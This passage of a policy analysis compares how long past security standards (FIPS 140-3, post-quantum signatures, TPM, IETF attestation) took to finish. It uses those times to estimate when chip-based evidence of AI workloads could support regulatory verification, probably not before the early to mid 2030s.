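Past standards give a rough idea of the pace.

| Standard | Start | Publication | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140-3 | First public draft, July 2007 | March 2019 | Almost 12 years |
| NIST's post-quantum signatures | Call for proposals, December 2016 | August 2024 | Almost 8 years |
| Entity Attestation Token | IETF working group, 2019 | April 2025 | About 6 years |
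| SPDM as ISO/IEC 25706 | DMTF's version 1.0, 2019 | February 2026 | About 6 years |
| IETF attestation architecture | Working group, 2019 | January 2023 | Almost 4 years |
| TPM 2.0 as ISO/IEC 11889 | Industry specification, 2014 | 2015 | About 1 year |

FIPS 140-3 took so long partly because NIST abandoned its own drafts and adopted the ISO/IEC text instead. ISO and IEC can be quick when an industry body gives them a finished document, as happened with the TPM, but the industry body also needs time to write it.

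Testing and replacing the hardware take longer still. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for chip firms to develop new governance features, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If work on a standard for workload evidence began in January 2027 and took four years, as the IETF's architecture did, it would end in January 2031. Laboratory validation lasting 29 months, as it did for the H100, and then four years of replacing older chips would push the end to mid-2037. Ansari expects the small group of countries that make advanced chips to lose their leverage between about 2032 and 2036.

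Much of this work could overlap, since makers can build to a draft and laboratories can start testing before the text is final. A regulator could also begin with existing chips and its own format, limited to identifying models on the servers of companies that cooperate. That might be possible around 2029 if the regulator had the legal power and the staff by the end of 2027. Evidence that holds up against an owner determined to evade the checks would more likely be available in the early or middle 2030s, when most of today's accelerators will have left service.
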